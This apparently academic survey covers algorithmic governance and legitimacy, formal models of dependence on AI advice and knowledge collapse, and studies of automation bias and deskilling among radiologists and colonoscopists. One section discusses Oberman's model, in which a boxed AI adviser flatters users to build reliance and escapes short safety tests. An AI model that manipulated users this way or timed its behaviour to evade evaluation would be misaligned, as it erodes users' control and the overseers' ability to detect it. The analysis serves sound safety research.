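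A pure instrumentalist has to conclude that the benefits agency became more legitimate when it installed the model. The model's opacity matters to her only if it causes mistakes. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain why understanding matters even when the decisions are good.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

Danaher takes his explanation from the political philosopher David Estlund, who wrote about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. As Danaher sets it out, the case for epistocracy goes like this:

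1. There are good outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people should judge how public decisions are made.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what these outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with an elite who know best.

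Estlund thinks this conclusion threatens anyone who cares mainly about outcomes, but he rejects it. On his view, a public body owes the people it binds a justification in terms they can understand, and superior knowledge doesn't supply one. Danaher adds several ways experts could fail to provide this justification. They may know more than they can put into words, or the public may be unable to follow them. People may also keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten what made its judgement better.

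Estlund had in mind a fairly stable class of clever people. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, drops that assumption, since a group might know best about only one kind of decision, and only for a while. What matters is that society gives someone authority because of their superior knowledge. Danaher thinks society can favour an algorithm for the same reason, as the benefits agency did when it replaced its caseworkers with a more accurate model.

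He calls a system of governance organised around computer algorithms an "algocracy". The sociologist A. Aneesh had already used the word for organisations in which algorithms structure what people do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher means the word to be neutral, and it covers systems that people supervise as well as fully automated ones. His argument that algocracy threatens legitimacy has two premises and a conclusion:

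1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher separates the worry that no one understands these systems from the worry that governments and companies collect people's data covertly. The second worry is about privacy, which was the European Court of Justice's objection in 2014 when it struck down a directive that had required telecoms companies to store customers' data for up to two years. A benefits agency could ask every claimant's permission to use their records and still process them in a way no one could understand.

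Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. People usually store similar things together, but Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, and workers fetch items by following routes it plots. Everyone knows the arrangement is meant to save space and time, but no one could find their way around without the software. Danaher fears that public decision-making could likewise move from systems that are easy to follow to ones that are not. He thinks trade secrecy, machine learning and building new algorithms on top of old ones make this more likely.

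Danaher argues that respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that lead to a decision. On his view, it is therefore not enough for claimants to know what the model is for and that it is usually right. He doesn't require an extremely detailed understanding, but it is hard to tell from his argument whether something in between, such as a list of the twenty facts that most affect the agency's scores, would be enough.

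The participation requirement is also less demanding than it sounds. Under the old caseworkers, claimants took part only indirectly, by sending in evidence, appealing to tribunals and voting, and they could still do all of this after the model arrived. The premise is more convincing if it is about whether people can do these things intelligently. A claimant who doesn't know which facts count can still send in evidence, but she has to guess what to send.

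### Why Danaher doubts both ways out

One response, which Danaher calls resistance, is to block or dismantle algocratic systems. He thinks this would be difficult, because people use the technologies that feed these systems every day and hardly notice them. More importantly, he doubts that it would be right. An understaffed tax authority may catch far more evasion if software searches its records, and the money pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also make procedures fairer by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into the software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them. For the benefits agency, resistance would mean 20,000 more wrong decisions a year, which is a lot to ask claimants to accept so that people can understand the system.

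The alternative is accommodation, which would keep the systems but find a way for people to understand and take part. Danaher first considers human review, but reviewers can't do much with a model that no one can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable models, ordinary citizens and judges would still depend on experts to explain them, so rule by algorithm would be replaced by the rule by experts that Estlund opposed. Danaher accepts that most modern government already depends on experts, but regards this as a compromise that people should improve on if they can.

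Danaher also considers using drugs or implants to improve people's reasoning, but bringing everyone up to the level of the cleverest human wouldn't help with a system that no human can follow. Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but this would give them more data without any more understanding. Each citizen might have a personal AI assistant to interpret the other systems, but Danaher objects that they would then depend on whoever built the assistant. He also points to chess, where teams of people and computers did best when the human deferred to the computer, and strong players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed it. He also suggests merging human minds with computers, but admits that this is highly speculative.

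Personal AI assistants have since become common, and a claimant can now show one her refusal letter. It may explain the law well, but it has no access to the agency's model, so any reason it gives for her score of 0.58 is a guess.

Danaher concludes that some combination of review and enhancement is the most promising option, though he isn't optimistic about it. His mixed view implies that using the accurate model has made the agency less legitimate in one respect and more legitimate in another. He doesn't say how to weigh the two, so his argument doesn't settle whether the agency should keep the model.

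### Did people understand the agency before?

Some philosophers reply that critics of algocracy compare real machines with ideal people. Few voters know how their benefits agency works, and they have little reason to find out, because studying it takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result. Even if the agency published a readable program, most people wouldn't read it. Those with the most at stake, such as claimants living in poverty, would often be the least able to afford the training needed to understand it.

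Officials may not understand their own decisions very well either. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer reviewed research on judges in 2010 and found that the reasons judges gave for their sentences did not reliably reflect what had influenced them. In one study, judges deciding on bail said they had weighed a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions followed a simple pattern of doing what the prosecutor recommended.

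The next part of the reply is meant to show that people already accept accurate decisions without explanations. Most people would want a caseworker to take advice from a colleague who never explains it, if the advice reduced her mistakes. Most would also welcome it if, after twenty years, she had developed a feel for claims that she couldn't put into words. It then seems inconsistent to object if she defers to the colleague whenever they disagree, provided that this makes her equally accurate. Nothing relevant seems to change if the colleague turns out to be a model. Someone who accepts each step should conclude that the agency may keep its model, at least while independent auditors can confirm that it is more accurate.

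The research on judges weakens any argument that relies on officials being transparent. The point about voters is less damaging, because a few people who understand an institution can check it on everyone else's behalf. Most voters have never read the agency's rulebook, but a welfare charity's lawyer has, and when she finds an unfair rule she can take it to court or tell a newspaper. Nobody can do this for the public if the model is too opaque for anyone to follow.

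### Who owes an explanation, and to whom?

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity can make a government less legitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, may be breaking a duty to account for her actions. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that anyone who considers government by algorithm illegitimate must find new grounds.

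The accurate model may still be illegitimate, but on Volkov's view a critic must identify whose right the agency has violated, because showing that no one understands the model isn't enough. In practice the critic can answer fairly easily, because the agency still has a minister and senior officials who chose the model, can withdraw it, and have the same duties they had before they bought it. Volkov's challenge is harder to meet in a system where the algorithm governs and no official is responsible for it.

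Lazar (2022) gives a fuller account of what officials owe in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He thinks that anyone who holds power over others must answer for what they use it for, how they use it and who gave them the right to it. Good decisions meet only the first requirement, so people would still have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator who decided everything well.

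Lazar argues that people have not authorised a power if they have no way to tell whether it is being used properly. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computer system and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. He can't prove that he is a constable, so she has no more reason to obey him than to obey anyone else, and the town has failed to give him authority.

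On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person whose claim they decided. If the accurate model refuses a claimant who doesn't qualify, she may have no complaint, since she got the right decision. Lazar says everyone else can still object, because the agency acts in their name and they can't tell whether it is acting as they authorised it to.

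He doesn't think the agency has to explain how the model works internally. It has to be able to show a reasonably competent citizen:

- which rules the system applies, and what data went into it;
- whether it treats similar claims alike, and whether a trivial change in a claim would reverse the result;
- which people made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

The agency could do much of this by keeping good records and running test claims, without anyone reading the model's weights. If publishing the details would help people cheat, it could explain them to elected representatives in private. Lazar similarly answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that an official can show what evidence she used and what procedure she followed without analysing her private motives.

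Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. He replies that medicine has three advantages: trials can verify that a drug works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. Governments often lack all three. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts that he would be arrested again, no one can check what he would have done if released.

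The benefits agency is somewhere in between. To establish that the model gets 7 claims in 100 wrong, auditors need to know the right answers. They can't use the old caseworkers' decisions, because a model that matched those would repeat the caseworkers' mistakes. They could ask a panel to spend a day on each of a thousand claims. This would work well for checking whether claimants' savings are under the limit, but careful panels may disagree about whether someone's pain prevents her from working. A claimant's interests also differ from those of a minister who wants to spend less. Lazar should therefore tolerate less opacity here than in medicine. He must call the agency's use of the model illegitimate if it can offer only accuracy figures, but the model may be acceptable, even though no one can read it, if the agency can provide the explanations on his list.

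Lazar thinks a community would still be less self-governing than it could be if it relied on models that even AI scientists can't understand. He compares two people who make the same choices, one because she understands them and the other because his horoscope told him to. Both do well, but the second is less in charge of his life. Lazar and Danaher both want more than accuracy and a statement of purpose, though neither demands a full technical explanation. They disagree mainly about feasibility, since Lazar thinks agencies could already provide the explanations that matter, whereas Danaher expects complexity and powerful interests to get in the way.

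It is also unclear who would check the explanations. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that publishing how a system works, or telling citizens what change would have altered a decision, still leaves them troublingly dependent on others. She wants explanations that make it easier for the public to scrutinise power. Abiri proposes practical substitutes for explaining every output. An agency could publish stable principles stating what its system will and won't do, send short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to ask for a review. Abiri's test for the accurate model is whether claimants could come to regard the agency's authority as justified, which the 7 per cent error rate can't establish.

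Explanations of a system's decisions also can't replace caseworkers who might have resisted a cruel order. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) treats such friction as essential to liberal democracy. An efficient system removes that friction even if the system is accurate and everyone can understand it.

### How far a moral argument can go

Danaher's first premise is about what people are entitled to, and philosophers can defend it by argument. His second, that reliance on algorithms reduces participation and comprehension, is partly a claim about how institutions behave. The warehouse example shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in benefits agencies or tax offices. If an agency used an opaque model only to check the work of caseworkers who still gave full reasons, claimants might lose very little.

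The argument also does not show that a loss of legitimacy would last. Danaher's phrase "invisible barbed wire", borrowed from the writer Evgeny Morozov, suggests that people will be trapped. But an agency that used an opaque model for one year and then scrapped it would have wronged people during that year, even if it easily returned to its old methods. Whether it could return would depend on the staff and skills it had kept.

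If the argument succeeds, a minister could not defend the agency's model just by pointing to 20,000 fewer mistakes, because the public would have lost something that this figure doesn't measure. She could still argue that the improvement was worth the loss, and she might be right in the case of claimants who would otherwise have gone without money they were owed.

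## Formal models of growing dependence on AI advice

The six-premise argument assumes that an institution gradually loses the skills it would need to take delegated decisions back. To model this formally, a researcher has to specify what makes dependence grow, and readers can then work out when it would level off or reverse. Showing that a real agency meets the model's conditions requires measuring the quantities in the equations, and so far researchers have measured very few of them.

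### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person who repeatedly takes advice from one AI system. The system can act only by sending messages, a kind of restriction that AI safety researchers call "boxing". This seems safe because people can always ignore what they read. Oberman asks whether it stays safe over a long relationship, in which people may gradually stop checking the advice.

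The central quantity is ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, a caseworker does what the system recommends a fifth of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Its value in the next round, ε′, is

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the system's messages increase it. Reliance grows more slowly as ε rises, because there is less independent behaviour left to replace.

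Suppose η is 0.03 a month and δ is 0.01, both hypothetical values. Starting from zero, reliance reaches 29 per cent after one year and 47 per cent after two, and levels off at η/(η + δ), which is 75 per cent. If the agency then withdraws the system, reliance shrinks by 1 per cent a month and takes nearly six years to halve. If it instead keeps the system but requires caseworkers to decide some claims unaided, and this raises δ to 0.03, reliance falls towards 50 per cent.

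The more worrying part of the model concerns why a system would build reliance. In each round, the system can give a plain, helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more engaging or flattering one, which builds some but is slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval. The less useful answer lowers approval by c in the current round. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on a system second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round.

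Whether this investment pays depends on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much future approval counts compared with approval now. The threshold is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

At or below γ*, the system earns the most by always giving the plain answer, and any existing reliance fades. Above γ*, if reliance does not fade by itself, the system earns the most by building reliance early to some high level, then stopping and benefiting from that reliance. This level approaches complete reliance as γ approaches 1.

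A single extra round can determine whether a system benefits from building reliance. Let c be 0.1, η 0.01, α 1 and γ 0.95, with no fading. One reliance-building message at the start of a session carries an immediate penalty of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. After discounting, the later gains are worth about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the penalty, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more. A ten-round safety test would therefore miss the reliance-building behavior.

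### Which safeguards work in the model

Oberman compares several ways of limiting the adviser's influence. An inspector could check before launch that the person hardly follows the advice and that no single message can shift her behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes the second test automatically, and as her reliance keeps rising, so does the shift it allows. A launch check therefore does not usefully limit the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last.

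Capping ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the limit can be loose. With γ at 0.9, a cap of 5 per cent guarantees only that she loses no more than half of what she could have obtained alone. A cap also does not undo earlier losses. If an agency closed its appeals office on a system's advice, limiting the system's influence afterwards would not reopen it.

Regular resets instead end the relationship before building reliance becomes worthwhile. In the example, resetting every 15 rounds removes the incentive to build it. But a reset has to change the person, because wiping a chatbot's memory would do little if its user came back with the same habits.

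Oberman defines the loss of control in these results by what a person could still guarantee for herself if the advice became as harmful as possible. In his simplest example, someone with ε at 0.6 can guarantee only 40 per cent of what she could achieve alone, even if the adviser has so far recommended exactly what she wanted to do. This is a reasonable measure of control, but a large loss doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed.

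### How far the advice model applies

The model leaves out accuracy, the most obvious reason to rely on advice. Reliance instead depends on how strongly messages cultivate it, so a caseworker who catches three bad recommendations in a morning trusts the system as much as before. Oberman chose this assumption as a worst case. If mistakes were easy to see and made people more careful, reliance could level off much lower or reverse.

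The person in the model also has only two options, to obey the message or to act as if she hadn't read it. A real caseworker might notice that a recommendation mentions a missing medical report, ask for the report and reach her own conclusion. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who can't, but he leaves open whether her control still declines steadily as reliance grows. The restriction to two options seems more realistic when the AI system is opaque, since a bare score of 0.58 gives a caseworker almost nothing to reason with. The model has no variable for opacity, but opacity may partly determine how well the model applies.

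The incentive to cultivate reliance applies more to a chatbot trained on users' ratings than to a benefits model trained on past claims, because caseworkers' approval plays no part in the benefits model's training. But a vendor that wants the agency to renew its contract might have a similar incentive. Oberman chose the values of α, η and c for illustration and calls the equation for reliance a caricature. If reliance earned no extra approval, the system would not be rewarded for building it, so α would be a good quantity to measure first.

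He also assumes that the person's unaided ability stays constant, though he acknowledges that it would decline with disuse and that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent this. A caseworker who stopped following the model could find that she no longer knew how to decide a claim.

### Dependence and permanent loss

Relying heavily on AI systems is different from being unable to stop relying on them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the two in their account of how delegation could end in disempowerment. In their pathway, people transfer important authority to AI systems, their influence weakens, they lose every realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and the process can stop at any step if people keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

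One model represents effective human agency by a number H between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence). Agency here means people's practical ability, working through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It doesn't require them to understand every component. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given some hazardous process such as spreading delegation.

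Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with humanity as a whole, but two hypothetical agencies show why they need both H and Q. The first lets its AI model decide almost every claim, but it keeps 200 trained caseworkers on other duties and can cancel the contract at a month's notice, so its H is low and its Q is high. The second uses its model only for advice, but it has stopped training caseworkers, and its last experienced ones retire in three years. Its H is still fairly high, while its Q may be much lower. An auditor who measured only present influence (H) would be wrongly reassured about the second agency.

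No one can yet calculate either number for a real institution. Sienicki and Sienicki say that H has no calibrated scale and leaves open how influence is distributed. They also give no equation for how delegation changes H over time. Their framework is better for sorting claims than for making predictions. But it sets a demanding standard for calling a loss permanent. Anyone who does so has to explain why recovery would remain impossible, because a failure to recover by some date isn't enough.

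### Knowledge that may not grow back

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers one such explanation, an economic model in which a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, such as knowledge of disability law or of how arthritis progresses. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as how far a particular claimant can walk. A caseworker who works through a hard claim gains some of both, and what she learns about the law spreads to her colleagues and successors.

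She makes the effort mainly to get this claim right, though, and the benefit to everyone else hardly affects her decision. If AI tells her the answer for this claim, she has less reason to work it out, and the shared stock of knowledge loses her contribution. Acemoglu and colleagues describe that stock by its precision X, which changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ².

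E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. More accurate AI lowers E. A smaller X lowers E further, because people gain less from working on a single case when they understand less about cases in general.

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its payoff falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Halving the payoff cuts effort to a quarter of its original level if the elasticity is 2, and to about 3 per cent if it is 5. The critical elasticity in the basic model is 4.

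If a stock of knowledge that is already small halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, while the payoff from effort falls by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 3, people still make 35 per cent of their former effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they make only 18 per cent, so the stock shrinks again, and each decline leads to another.

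Below the critical value, general knowledge therefore settles at one positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but knowledge would recover from any remaining amount if people stopped using the AI. Above the critical value, there is a tipping point below which general knowledge declines towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, the high-knowledge outcome disappears, and knowledge declines towards zero from any starting level. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse".

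A critical elasticity of 4 is high. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay, for instance, are below 1, although people may give up learning more readily than income. The threshold also depends on details of the model, and would be 8 if general knowledge grew only with the square root of effort.

### What could prevent the collapse

In both cases, more accurate AI at first makes people better off because they make better decisions, but beyond some point it makes them worse off because they know less. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, if knowledge has already fallen too far, the best policy of this kind is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A benefits agency that followed this policy would knowingly make more wrong decisions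 about current claimants so that its future staff knew more, which would be very hard to defend to the people it refused.

Other remedies do not have this drawback. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help. An agency could start by having caseworkers write up difficult claims for one another. Compulsory training also helps, because it makes people's effort depend less on the immediate benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues give the minimum years of medical training as an example.

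Much of the pessimism in these models comes from assuming that context-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who must interpret a recommendation before treating anyone, but less so when a system acts by itself. If the system correctly approves a disability claim, the claimant gets her money whether or not anyone understands disability law. An agency using such a system could lose its knowledge of the law and still make good decisions. The harm would come later, when the law changed or the model failed and nobody knew enough to notice.

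The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. If AI also helps people pool what they know, very accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero unless the pooling improves fast enough. If AI produces new general knowledge, as it can where a computer can check a mathematical proof, general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. An AI adviser whose reasons caseworkers could learn from might weaken this effect further, but an opaque score would not.

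In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues that including overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. In an agency, people who learned the work before the AI arrived could teach those who came after. That would surely slow the decline, but would stop it only if the new staff learned enough to teach others in turn. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, Enrique Ide (2025) has modelled how this teaching can fail. When firms automate entry-level tasks, novices spend less time working with experts, and unwritten knowledge doesn't pass to the next generation.

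It may also matter whether everyone relies on the same AI. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that pool information. They find that specialised local systems reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning about at least one topic. If an AI system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. By this reasoning, a benefits agency might do better with a system trained on its own claims than with the general model that every other agency uses.

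### What researchers have measured

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that it contains no estimate of the elasticity on which the collapse depends. They think researchers could estimate this elasticity and the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete from field data, but that it would be harder to establish how much a person's effort adds to shared knowledge. Their simplified version of the model uses a slightly different elasticity, the response of effort to the accuracy of AI rather than to its payoff, so a measurement of one could not simply be compared with the critical value of 4 for the other.

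The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. This fits the model, since a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves nothing for others to read. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers' reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists but researchers can't see it.

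They also raise the possibility that people use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and share what they learn. If this happened widely enough, the model's central mechanism would fail. A caseworker who no longer spent her mornings checking bank statements might spend them on the twenty hardest claims and write guidance for the office. Or her managers might give her twice as many claims to approve. The choice is theirs, so an equation for her effort cannot predict it.

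### When falling skill looks like falling error

An agency could itself measure one part of this, which is whether its reviewers can still recognise a wrong decision. The usual statistics may suggest improvement when that ability is declining. In an invented example, an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers check a random sample of 5,000, of which 100 are wrong. At first they catch 80 per cent of the errors. After some years of mostly agreeing with the model, they catch 30 per cent.

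| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the sample | 100 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Errors they report | 80 | 30 |
| Reported error rate | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| True error rate | 2% | 2% |

The reported error rate has fallen by more than half, although the decisions are as bad as before. A minister might reasonably conclude that the model had improved and halve the number of reviewers. The remaining reviewers would have less time for each claim, so their skill might decline further and the reported error rate might fall again.

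The reported error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the true rate can't be calculated without knowing that share. The agency can measure it by planting known errors. If it mixes 200 decisions that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which they are, and they find 60, they are catching 30 per cent. Dividing the reported rate of 0.6 per cent by 0.3 then gives a true rate of 2 per cent. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

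The correction is approximate. With only 200 planted errors, the share that reviewers truly catch could be anywhere from about 24 to 36 per cent, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. The sample of real claims adds further uncertainty. The test is still precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 80 per cent.

False alarms can distort the statistics more. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 1 per cent of the 4,900 correct decisions, they report 49 extra errors. The total is then 79 and the reported rate 1.58 per cent, almost the same as in the good years, so the statistics no longer show the fall in skill. Dividing by 0.3 would now give an error rate above 5 per cent. To avoid this, the agency would also have to plant some decisions it knows to be right, or have someone independent confirm each reported error.

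The method depends most of all on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones, a true error rate of 2 per cent will be estimated as 1 per cent. Matching the difficulty is hard with an opaque model, because staff who don't know why the model goes wrong may not be able to invent the kinds of mistake it makes. Decisions that tribunals have overturned are more realistic, but they come only from people who appealed.

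Someone also has to know that the planted decisions are wrong, so an agency would do well to assemble them while it still has caseworkers who can decide a difficult claim from the file alone. If it waits until it suspects that its reviewers have lost their skill, it may have no one left who can do this.

Repeating the test every few months would show how quickly reviewers were losing skill and whether a remedy, such as having them decide some claims before seeing the model's answer, was restoring it. Researchers could also use the results to estimate the decline in unaided ability, which Oberman leaves out of his model.

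## Experiments and usage studies of people who rely on AI

In the formal models, people come to follow an AI system's advice, and in some they also lose ability or knowledge as a result. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though more often with doctors and programmers than with officials.

### Do officials trust machines too much?

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people trust machines too much. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who were told it came from an algorithm followed it no more often than the others.

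The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". The result is worrying if staff are relied on to catch a model's mistakes, because they may let through the ones that match their prejudices.

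The first two experiments tested ordinary citizens, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The civil servants did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but if so, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

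These experiments tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. Someone who accepts bad advice from both would show no bias on this test, even though she would still be accepting a machine's output against the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment with this result. Researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Bad advice from an AI could still do more harm in a benefits agency, because a single model may advise every caseworker in the country, while a human adviser misleads only one office.

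Dutch police officers were also selective about which advice they accepted. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, in which officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. An officer with good judgement could therefore overrule a faulty recommendation, but a biased officer would overrule a correct one, so a fair system would do little to correct that officer's bias. If caseworkers behave the same way, human review will remove errors that look odd to them but not those they would have made anyway.

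### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, tested how wrong advice affects doctors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but its accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

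Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in use and no patient's health depended on the answers. These differences could affect the result in either direction. Radiologists might take more care with real patients, but a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases gives them less reason to stay alert than one that is wrong thirty times in a hundred.

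A missing warning can also mislead people. In another small study, ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39 per cent when they worked with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so these results also don't show how often this happens in ordinary screening. But a benefits agency that used a model to flag doubtful refusals could have the same problem, because caseworkers might look less carefully at refusals the model had not flagged.

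Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a large language model. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other group. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat.

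Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is old by 2026 standards, and a better model might have helped more. Even so, the trial shows that people with access to good advice do not necessarily use it well.

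Patients can still benefit from AI. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, whereas the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram, found 5.0. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. A radiologist who usually follows an accurate system will usually be right. The other experiments cast doubt only on her ability to recognise when the system is wrong, which is what agencies need from the people they employ to review a model's decisions.

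### Colonoscopists who go back to working alone

Deskilling concerns how people perform without the AI. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for it because clinics can count how often doctors find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible growths on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations after. At the earlier rate, they would have found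 adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly learned to work without the software.

This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and something else may have changed during those months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the earlier and later patients differed, and that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who were examined without AI were chosen at random. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences between the patients. At least one of these differences should have raised the detection rate, because the later group included more men, who were more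 likely to have adenomas.

The decline was also less clear on other measures. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

According to The Hospitalist, the Polish researchers had not expected the decline to be larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger decline may instead be regression to the mean, because a centre that has had three unusually good months will probably do less well in the next three, whether or not it adopts AI.

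Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because they could do this without laboratory results.

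| Doctors | What they had to find | Without AI, before using it | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

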